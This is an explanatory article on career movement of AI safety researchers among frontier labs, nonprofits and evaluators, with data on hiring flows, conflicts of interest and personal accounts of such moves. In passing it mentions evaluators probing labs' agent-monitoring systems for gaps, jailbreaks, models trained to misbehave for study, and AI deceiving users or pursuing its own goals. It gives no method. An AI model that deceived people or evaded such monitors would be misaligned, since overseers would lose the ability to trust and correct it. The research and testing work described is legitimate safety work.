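# Movement of researchers between AI safety nonprofits, evaluators and frontier labs

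## Who moves between AI labs, safety nonprofits and evaluators?

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Outside universities, they work mainly in three kinds of organization: companies that build the most capable AI models, nonprofits that study the risks of those models, and external evaluators that test them. Many researchers have worked in more than one kind.

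Over about seven years, Daniel Ziegler moved from a frontier lab to a safety nonprofit, then to an evaluator, and then back to a lab. *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes how he dropped out of a machine-learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. According to his METR staff profile, *Daniel Ziegler*, he spent three years at OpenAI, where he worked on the language model GPT-3, and then two years at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. After that he led research on AI agents at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests the companies' models. He has since left METR, and a footnote to a 2025 METR paper lists his employer as Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and says he did his work on the paper while at METR.

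### What each kind of organisation does

Frontier labs, or "labs", are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each of these three has at least one safety team to study or reduce the risks of its models. The labs pay these researchers a salary and, usually, company shares or options.

Much of their work consists of training the lab's own models and studying their output. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to write text that people prefer. They had the model produce four continuations of a text and paid contractors to pick the best. They trained a second model to predict the contractors' choices, then adjusted GPT-2 to produce text that the second model rated highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. After 5,000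 comparisons, people preferred the adjusted model's text to the original's 86% of the time. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later became a standard step in building chatbots. The team used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but their public code worked only with a version that had 124 million.

A safety nonprofit is an organisation outside the labs, funded mainly by donations, that researches AI risks or how to reduce them. Its researchers can do similar experiments, but they often have to use models that anyone can download. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at Redwood to build a filter that would almost never let through a sentence in which a character gets hurt. The team trained an openly available model on fan fiction and hired contractors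 to write injuries that the filter would miss. Then they retrained it on those misses and had the contractors try again. By the end, a contractor with a purpose-built search tool needed 26 minutes on average to fool the filter, up from 13. The team also made minor use of OpenAI's GPT-3, to paraphrase the contractors' examples and so produce more of them.

Some nonprofit work hardly needs a large model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), in Berkeley, looks for mathematical explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there, describes its reputation as unusually theoretical and abstract. ARC lists among its recent projects a public contest to improve its methods for estimating what small random networks will output.

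A third-party evaluator ("evaluator" for short) is a body outside a lab that tests the lab's models or reviews its safety claims. Much of the daily work is making tests and measuring how hard they are for people. For the METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. They timed skilled professionals in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They also ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Evaluators also criticise what labs write about themselves. METR's *Updates* includes two reviews, from October and November 2026, of sections of an Anthropic risk report, along with pre-release tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models.

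Evaluators need a lab's permission to test a model before release, and that permission can be narrow. When OpenAI let a team at ARC test GPT-4 in 2023, the team could not retrain the model and did not get the final version. The team, which later became METR, worked under a confidentiality agreement and has since said that the exercise should not be called an audit. Such access also restricts what colleagues can tell each other. At METR, only the researchers directly involved get information about unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026).

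Evaluators differ most in who pays them. METR relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. It has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. It also takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. By contrast, Apollo Research, a London evaluator known for testing whether models deceive their users, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, and turns down work where the fee depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers pay for it.

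The categories overlap in some cases, so an organisation's dealings with labs are a better guide to its role than its legal form. METR is both a nonprofit and an evaluator. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Redwood is mostly a research nonprofit, but in 2026 one of its employees helped test a monitoring system inside OpenAI.

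### Who founded the main organisations

| Organisation | Kind | Founded | Founders | Where they had worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Nonprofit | 2000, as the Singularity Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Independent |
| Google DeepMind (home of a safety team) | Lab | 2010, as DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Hassabis and Legg: University College London |
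| OpenAI | Lab | 2015 | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others | Altman: Y Combinator; Brockman: Stripe; Sutskever: Google |
| Anthropic | Lab | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown and others | OpenAI |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Nonprofit | 2021 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | 2021 | Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and others | Shlegeris: MIRI |
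| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | 2022 | Adam Gleave, Karl Berzins | Gleave: University of California, Berkeley |
| METR | Evaluator | 2022, as a team at ARC; independent since December 2023 | Beth Barnes | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator | 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn and others | Hobbhahn: University of Tübingen |
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluator (government) | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | UK government | – |
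| Transluce | Nonprofit | 2024 | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Berkeley; Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Goodfire | Company that studies the inner workings of models | 2024 | Eric Ho, Dan Balsam, Tom McGrath | McGrath: Google DeepMind |

The date for Google DeepMind is the company's, because its safety team formed within it. OpenAI stands out as a source of founders, since people who had worked there started Anthropic, ARC and the team that became METR. The field also has other origins. University researchers helped start FAR.AI, Apollo and Transluce, and MIRI is older than any of the labs.

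"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) had eight authors, all then at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown later helped found Anthropic, and Christiano founded ARC. Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind and later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Ziegler took the route described above.

### The four kinds of move

Four kinds of move matter most for the relation between labs and the people who study or check them:

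- Nonprofit to lab. Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic, where he came to lead a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety work.
- Lab to nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo* describes as a former OpenAI researcher, now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI.
- Evaluator to lab. Ziegler's move from METR to Anthropic is an example.
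- Lab to evaluator. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start the testing team at ARC.

People also move from one lab to another, as Jan Leike did when he joined Anthropic in May 2024 after co-leading a large safety project at OpenAI. Others move from a nonprofit to an evaluator, as Ziegler did from Redwood to METR. These moves matter because a tester who joined an evaluator from a nonprofit may still have worked at a lab earlier.

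In each of these cases, the researcher leaves one employer for another. Several looser arrangements look similar from outside.

In a joint project, people from two organisations work together while each stays on their own payroll, so author lists are a poor guide to who has changed jobs. Redwood's 2022 paper has twelve authors, four of whom also appear on METR's 2025 paper. But the Redwood paper lists one of the four, Lawrence Chan, as a member of the University of California, Berkeley, who did the work at Redwood, so counting every author as an employee would misrepresent his career.

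A fellowship is a fixed-term post, often meant as training, with no promise of a job at the end. One engineer who had worked on Google's Gemini models spent a term in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and then worked with Redwood through the Astra Fellowship. Careful people could disagree about whether someone like this has moved from a lab to a nonprofit, because the answer depends on whether a fellowship counts as a job.

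In a placement, an employee works temporarily inside another organisation and then returns to their employer. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, to see what they would miss. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood. An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access close to that of the lab's own staff, and differs from them mainly in still being employed by an outside evaluation organisation.

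A board appointment can give a researcher a formal role at a lab without a change of employer, as Christiano's career shows. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded ARC, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's own announcement he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. ARC remained his employer, so a table of job changes would not show the appointment.

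### Conflicts of interest and the two senses of independence

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could bias someone's professional judgment. A tester who hopes Anthropic will hire her has a conflict when she grades one of its models, even if she grades it fairly. The usual remedy is recusal, which means removing the person from the assessment. Christiano was still a technical adviser to the US government when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to the announcement, he would recuse himself in his government role from matters concerning OpenAI and from model evaluations.

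Shares are the financial stake that most often outlasts a job. Labs commonly grant employees shares or options that they earn gradually over several years. Employees who leave usually keep the part they have earned, called vested equity, and lose the rest. An engineer who leaves a lab halfway through a four-year grant might keep half of it, so if she joins an evaluator, her savings still rise and fall with the lab she may have to assess. She may not be able to sell her shares quickly, because former staff of a privately held lab can generally sell only when the company allows it. Apollo Research handles this by recusing anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.

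Independence has two senses. An evaluator is independent in fact when the party it assesses does not sway its judgment. For example, a tester who finds a serious flaw a week before a launch would report it just as she would for any other lab's model. An evaluator is independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that its judgment is swayed. If the same tester still held shares in the lab, her report might be just as honest, but an outsider would have reason to question it.

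METR's conflict policy covers both real and apparent conflicts of interest, and commits it to reduce them where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain. Disclosure mainly helps with appearance, since it lets readers allow for a conflict but doesn't remove it. A conflict can also be real without being apparent. A tester with no shares and no friends at a lab might soften a finding because her employer needs the lab's permission to test its next model, and nobody reading her disclosures would know.

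## What do the data show about safety researchers' careers?

No one seems to keep a full record of safety researchers' moves between labs, nonprofits and evaluators, and no academic study seems to follow them from job to job. The large datasets cover engineers at the big AI companies, whether or not they work on safety. Datasets on safety staff are much smaller, and most come from programmes reporting on their own graduates. Together they support a few rough conclusions, mainly about Anthropic, which gains far more technical staff than it loses.

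### Engineers who move between labs

The best-known figure comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that keeps a database of people's careers. According to its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) gives the report's ratio for Google DeepMind as almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

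The ratio covers engineers of every kind, so someone who makes Anthropic's chatbot run faster counts the same as someone who tests it for deception. Safety staff are such a small part of the labs' workforce that the ratio would change little even if they were all moving in the opposite direction.

The ratios are also more than a year old. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) has no new ratios, but it describes the database, which tracks more than 650 million people. The database relies at least partly on LinkedIn. SignalFire left Meta's AI lab out of its analysis of frontier labs because LinkedIn does not list it separately from Meta.

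The 2025 report also gives retention rates for recruits: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains the Anthropic figure as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. If DeepMind kept its recruits almost as well as Anthropic did, a general urge to leave DeepMind can't explain much of the 11-to-1 ratio, unless the people who left had mostly been there longer. SignalFire's researchers thought this likely, saying that some of the gap was to be expected because Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger team of long-serving staff who were ready to move.

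A newer dataset covers a group a little closer to safety researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company. Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

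Zeki also found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. The remaining 40% would include anyone who left for METR or a safety nonprofit, as well as the founders of start-ups. Zeki excludes managers, so the head of a safety team might not be counted, and it warns that public information may undercount staff.

### How growth can look like preference

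A fast-growing lab will gain people from nearly every other employer, even if nobody prefers working there. This table uses invented numbers to show how.

| Invented employer | Staff on 1 January | Leave during the year (10%) | Vacancies during the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Lab | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 100% |
| Slow Lab | 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 10% |
| All safety nonprofits together | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 10% |

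Suppose everyone who leaves a job picks one of the industry's vacancies at random. Fast Lab has 11% of the vacancies, so it gets 44 of the 400 people who leave Slow Lab. Slow Lab has 8%, so it gets 8 of the 100 who leave Fast Lab. Fast Lab therefore gains 5.5 people from Slow Lab for every one it loses to it. The nonprofits send 11 people to Fast Lab and get 2 back, which is the same ratio.

The two ratios match because only the hiring rates matter when everyone is equally likely to leave. Fast Lab hires 110 people for every 100 it already has, and the others hire 20 per 100. Growth also distorts the measure Zeki uses. Fast Lab has 11 arrivals per departure and Slow Lab has 2, even though their staff are equally likely to quit.

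The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the real figures growth explains. According to Nolan, Zeki found that research and engineering headcount had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If 10% of each lab's staff left every year and chose their next job at random, Anthropic would gain about 4.4 people from DeepMind for each one it lost to DeepMind, and about 1.5 from OpenAI for each one it lost to OpenAI. Replacing the 10% with leaving rates calculated from SignalFire's retention figures raises these ratios to about 4.6 and 2.4.

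SignalFire's actual ratios were almost 11 for DeepMind and 8 for OpenAI, so growth could explain a good part of the imbalance with DeepMind but much less of the imbalance with OpenAI. The calculation is crude because the growth rates are averages over several years and the two firms count different sets of jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and could recruit people they already knew, and pay may have mattered too, so the rest of the imbalance doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for Anthropic's approach to safety.

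These data don't directly measure moves between nonprofits and labs. But labs have been growing much faster than most nonprofits, so we should expect a net flow from nonprofits to labs even if researchers had no preference between them.

### What training programmes report

The best data on people who set out to work on safety come from MATS, a mentoring programme. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (making AI systems do what people intend, or limiting the damage if they don't), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities (making AI more powerful).

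The two alignment groups make up 78% of the replies, but the share among all alumni could be quite different because more than half of them didn't reply. If the 72 respondents are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in all. If none of the other 85 were doing alignment work, the share would be about 36%, and if all of them were, it would be about 90%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but 78% may be too high, because people with a job in the field have more reason to answer a survey about it.

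The survey also can't show how many alumni went to labs, because members of safety teams at labs generally ticked "alignment/control", as did people at nonprofits. When a reader asked for the labs' share, MATS replied that it was researching where each person had ended up and would publish the results separately.

The line between safety and capabilities work was also blurry. Three alumni of these programmes said that they worked on capabilities, although two of them answered too late to be included in the published percentages. In the job descriptions MATS quotes, one was on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Another did "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third worked with start-ups meant to make AI safer. MATS originally put the capabilities share at 7%, then cut it to 1.4% after removing people outside the survey's scope. The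 share could change this much because so few people were involved.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that the replies lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and suggests treating them as an upper bound on the programme's effect. A table in its analysis gives the share of each cohort at "AI safety" organisations and the share at frontier labs. In the most recent cohort these are 94% and 100% of 18 people, so the columns overlap. The lab column is also hard to reconcile with MATS's statement that at least half of the respondents work at safety nonprofits or companies, so it is not a reliable measure of the share of alumni who join labs. The survey also had categories for government and academia, but the table has no column for either.

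In the call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, which is higher than any figure in its 2024 survey. More than 200 of them were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood, METR and Apollo. This combined total doesn't show how many went to labs, government, nonprofits or evaluators. In mid-2026 MATS repeated the 80% figure, again only for people who had graduated before 2025, but its call for the summer 2026 programme gave "about 80%" for alumni with no cut-off date. All three statements are recruitment notices, and MATS has an interest in reporting a high number to attract good applicants.

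Even if the 80% figure is right, it reflects whom MATS admits more than what happens to people who want to work on safety. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme and around 120 received offers. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, gives a much lower figure for BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, with 37% working full-time in AI safety. That figure needs some caution because the site's numbers don't always match its sources. The site also states that 39% of MATS alumni were hired by research organisations and a further 22% went on to a master's degree or PhD, but its own automated fact-check found neither figure in the source it cites.

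In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay examined 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships and also found that roughly 80% were working in AI safety. But he used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who counted, and described the results as indicative only. A third of the profiles (218) were from MATS, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

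Clay estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He left out the labs' safety staff, who matter most for this subject. His firmest finding is that about 11% of the fellows, and 20% of those from ERA, a British fellowship, did another fellowship afterwards. A count of people "still in AI safety" a few months after a programme therefore includes some who are still in training.

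### How many people there are to move

To turn a number of moves into a rate, one needs to know how many people could have moved. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview, passes on an estimate of about 600 people in technical AI safety and about 500 in policy and governance, measured in full-time equivalents. The underlying count dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organisations with the help of an AI tool, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. An earlier estimate of his, for 2022, was 400 in total. Sorted by employer, the 2025 count looks like this:

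| Employer | Technical | Policy and other non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 85 | 20 |
| METR and Apollo Research | 50 | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | – | 60 |
| All others (mostly nonprofits, university groups and small companies) | 435 | 384 |
| Total | 620 | 489 |

Readers of the count found that it was too low for some organisations and too high for others. A researcher at a centre in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, while the list had 10. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The count also largely omits Chinese groups and Anthropic's policy staff. It covers organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out professors who work on the same problems but don't call their work AI safety.

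The labs' row is the least certain. Olson roughly estimated the labs' safety staff for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her result as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the 2025 count had 15 doing technical work. OpenAI can't have hired that many safety researchers in the six months between the counts, so they must measure different things. The 2025 count included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on how models work internally. Mentat notes that Olson's category has no clear definition.

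The turnover rate therefore depends on which staff count is used. If ten people left OpenAI's safety teams in a year, that would be two-thirds of the staff by one count and 5% by the other.

The only data on government are headcounts. The UK AI Security Institute has 75 people, but these sources don't show how many of them used to work at labs or how many have since gone to one.

### Who goes missing from lists of job changes

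A list of job changes by named people in AI safety can easily miss departures. For example, it could show 20 moves to Anthropic and none from it (the numbers are invented) even if some people had left.

Zero departures can't be right, since several people have publicly left Anthropic. SignalFire's retention figure implies that about one in five Anthropic recruits leaves within two years, or about four of 20 arrivals. Four departures would reduce the net gain from 20 to 16 and change the ratio of arrivals to departures from 20:0 to 5:1. With ten departures, the net gain would be 10 and the ratio 2:1. Anthropic would have a net loss of staff only if the list were missing more than 20 departures. A list like this can therefore show the correct direction of the flow even if it is badly wrong about the size.

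Such a list is a convenience sample of the cases that were easiest to find. These tend to be well-known people and an organisation's current staff, and both groups overrepresent arrivals relative to departures. A person who joined Anthropic in 2022 and left quietly a year later would not appear on its current staff page. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. That figure has the same survivor bias, because it excludes anyone who came from Apple and has already left OpenAI.

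Even carefully compiled data would miss some moves. According to Nolan, Google DeepMind reportedly holds some AI researchers to non-compete clauses of six to 12 months, during which they receive their normal salary but have no active work. Their profiles may therefore still list DeepMind for up to a year after they stopped working there. Comparing a researcher's employer at only two dates can also miss someone who left and came back. For example, Lilian Weng left OpenAI, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and was reported in 2026 to be returning to OpenAI, according to Axios.

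Labs' vague job titles add a further problem. One MATS alumnus told MATS they were about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff". The job was on Evan Hubinger's team, working on models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Zeki's dataset includes members of technical staff but has no way to separate those who do safety research from those who build products. A researcher who moves from a safety team to a product team at the same lab may keep the title, and no dataset based on employers would show the change.

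### The data that would settle it

A better dataset would list everyone who held a safety research job at a lab, nonprofit, evaluator or government institute on a fixed past date, such as 1 January 2022, and follow their careers from then on. It would also add everyone who took such a job later. Old staff pages, author lists and fellowship rolls would supply most of the names. Compilers would keep people on the list after they left the field, since they are the people missing from today's sources.

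For each job, the dataset would need:

- the employer, the team and the dates on which the person actually started and stopped work
- roughly how much of the person's time went to safety research, with a description of the work as well as the title
- whether it was a permanent job, a fellowship or a temporary placement
- what the person did next, with "unknown" and "left the field" as possible answers
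- for evaluators' staff, which labs they had assessed in the two years before they left

The last item would show whether evaluators' staff tend to join the labs whose models they have tested. Each organisation would also have to report its headcount and vacancies every year. Analysts could then calculate moves per 100 people per year and compare that rate with the rate growth alone would produce, as in the example of Fast Lab.

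To find out what researchers prefer, the compilers would also need to ask about rejected job offers. A researcher who chose a nonprofit over a lab offering three times the salary reveals more about preferences than dozens of moves by people who had only one offer. People might not want a future employer to see these details, so an outside body would have to collect them confidentially and publish only totals.

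A full census of the field would be tedious, but a small team could complete one even if the 2025 count of 1,100 people is too low by half.

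## Why do researchers leave nonprofits for lab safety teams?

The labs' growth alone would draw some researchers from nonprofits, but those who publicly explain the move usually say they expect to do more useful research at a lab. These explanations call for some caution, because people announcing a new job to friends and former colleagues have reason to stress their better motives. But several are unusually frank, and a year later one researcher compared his expectations with what had happened.

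### From fellowship to job offer

On the usual route into a lab's safety team, a newcomer joins a training programme, writes a first paper there with a mentor, works at a nonprofit or on a joint project with the lab, and then gets an offer. It's unclear how many people follow all four steps.

Researchers often start with MATS or the Astra Fellowship, and Redwood Research points people who want a fellowship to both. A paper written during the fellowship gives employers something to judge when the applicant has no relevant degree or job. Employers learn more from a joint project, because the lab's staff see how someone works before they make an offer. Evan Hubinger had already written a paper with Anthropic when he left MIRI for the company. Before Fabien Roger left Redwood for Anthropic, he had often talked with Ethan Perez, who leads the safety team Roger joined.

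Anthropic now runs a fellowship through which researchers can move into safety work at the company without first working at a nonprofit. Fellows choose a safety project from ideas that Anthropic's researchers pitch, and spend four months on it. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts then joined the company full-time to work on safety.

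Other figures for the same programme differ a little. In a job posting, Anthropic said over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, while Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25 to 50% across cohorts. All of these could be right, since some fellows turn offers down and cohorts vary. If 35% of 200 fellows joined, that would be 70 people, or fewer if some of the 200 haven't finished. Even 50 would be a lot in a field where the 2025 count found only 85 technical safety staff at the three largest labs. Many of Anthropic's recruits may therefore never have held a job at a nonprofit.

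### What a lab offers besides pay

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists what a safety researcher might gain at a lab: stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments, more information and stronger colleagues. 80,000 Hours last made major changes to the article in August 2024.

When Fabien Roger left Redwood for Anthropic, he said he might do better or more influential research there, and promised to reconsider the decision within months and publish his views. A year later, he wrote that he had most underestimated the value of data. At Anthropic he could study how hundreds of employees used AI coding agents and see data from the training of the company's main models.

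Above all, he had overestimated how much a lab would help with experiments that outsiders could also run, at least compared with a well-funded nonprofit like Redwood. He also thought people overrated private access to the newest models for his kind of research, partly because openly available models were not far behind. He had produced fairly little over the year, which he attributed largely to choosing projects without good enough core ideas. He decided to stay but to work more closely with two former Redwood colleagues.

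This is one person's experience, and Roger notes that others disagree about the experiments. The value of unreleased models also depends on the research topic. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz pointed out that behaviours such as deception can appear suddenly in a new generation of models. Someone who studies those behaviours may need the newest model to find them in time. Someone who studies how models work internally can still learn plenty from an older, openly available one, because researchers understand so little about any of them.

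Anthropic's fellows don't get much of this access. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, they mainly use openly available models and paid services that any developer can use. Each has about $15,000 a month to spend on computing.

Some researchers want their work to affect a product that millions of people use. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, considered founding a security nonprofit and had several potential funders, but he instead moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, initially for a year. He gave three reasons in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He could influence how models were designed before their release, he thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people's projects, and he could easily reverse the decision. If he disliked Anthropic, he could leave after two months without harming others, but he would have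 to stay at a nonprofit for two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money.

The third reason puts even well-funded new nonprofits at a disadvantage, because founding one requires a commitment of years that taking a job doesn't. Carlini's case also shows that labs differ. He left DeepMind because its leadership had made it harder to publish research on security flaws, and he joined Anthropic after more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff. He acknowledged receiving some special treatment, so another recruit might not get the same assurances.

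A lab can also put research to use quickly. One Anthropic fellow developed a method that uses only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic, the method became a key component of the safeguards on its released models. A nonprofit could have published the same method but would have had to persuade a lab to adopt it.

In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023), Hubinger wrote that language models were becoming "quite scary" and that he wanted to be closer to the action. He expected that working near current models would improve both his theoretical research and his experiments. He had nothing in particular against MIRI, but when a reader asked for criticism, he said that its hiring standards were too high and that it should hire more researchers.

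### Pay and shares

Nonprofit salaries can be high. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, offers between $250,000 and $500,000 a year in its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* advertisement. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, or about $200,000 a year, so a fellow who moved to Transluce would get a raise. Other nonprofits may pay much less, and a fellow's stipend does not indicate what a lab pays its permanent researchers.

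Nonprofits can't offer shares. Axios reports that some AI researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company goes public. Some also worry that their skills will lose value as AI systems do more of the work of building new models, which gives them a reason to earn as much as they can now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

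These reports concern leading AI researchers in general, and safety researchers may care less about money. Neither Hubinger nor Carlini mentioned pay among his reasons, and Roger said he would weigh personal matters other than money. But money may affect who stays as well as who joins. 80,000 Hours points out that labs often reward staff for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some people find this keeps them in a job they think they should leave.

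### Carlsmith's case for joining a lab

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. He led a team there that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave. According to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile by the research organisation Forethought, he still works on the constitution.

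Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, argues for the move while taking a bleak view of the industry. He thinks that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He believes that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try with today's knowledge. He joined anyway because he believes that:

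- Labs can do some useful things that outsiders can't do as well, such as safety research on the newest models, setting standards that rivals copy, and giving credible warnings of danger.
- Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and their value outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race between labs.
- Even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, a particular job there can still do good.
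- Restraining AI development is extremely important, but people also need to learn how to make AI safe, which is what many proposed pauses would buy time for.
- His own background suits him especially well to work on Claude's constitution.

The claim about particular jobs matters most, because it lets Carlsmith's argument hold even if he is wrong about Anthropic. He is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm. He also distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic to do the right thing at great commercial cost.

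Carlsmith raises the objection that better wording in the constitution might not help much, because most of the danger comes from models that would disobey it. He replies that a model could also cause a disaster by following its instructions, as King Midas did by getting exactly what he wished for. The wording may also affect how hard it is to make a model obey, and it matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

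This reply shows that the job could be useful, but not that it is more useful than what Carlsmith could have done elsewhere. He says this comparison is a large source of his doubt about the move, and that he won't explain his thinking on it. So even a reader who accepts all his general claims can't tell whether he made the right choice.

Critics also worry that safety researchers make a company racing to develop AI look more trustworthy than it is. Carlsmith accepts that his move is a partial endorsement, since he would feel less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. He tries to limit this effect by listing his disagreements with the company. He thinks he is much more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He also criticises Anthropic's former use of secret non-disparagement agreements,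 which forbade departing employees to criticise it. But politicians or customers who haven't read his list, and know only that Anthropic employs many well-known safety researchers, will still get the wrong impression.

Another objection is that safety work speeds up development of the products it is meant to make safe. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI's researchers tested on GPT-2 in 2019. It makes models easier to control, and therefore more useful and easier to sell. 80,000 Hours agrees that the method has arguably accelerated the field, but guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk overall. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, similarly argued on The Cognitive Revolution that AI would advance fast anyway, and that he would rather it did so with a thriving group of safety researchers than without one. Neither estimates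 how much this work accelerates AI or how much it reduces risk, so others can reasonably reject their judgment.

### Should safety staff hold shares?

In his essay, Carlsmith said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A reader asked why he would take shares at all, arguing that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum if it is found unsafe.

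Suppose a safety researcher holds $2 million of her company's shares and recommends delaying a model, and the delay cuts the company's value by 10%. Her recommendation costs her $200,000. If the company had paid her only in cash, she would have lost nothing directly, though she might still worry about annoying her boss.

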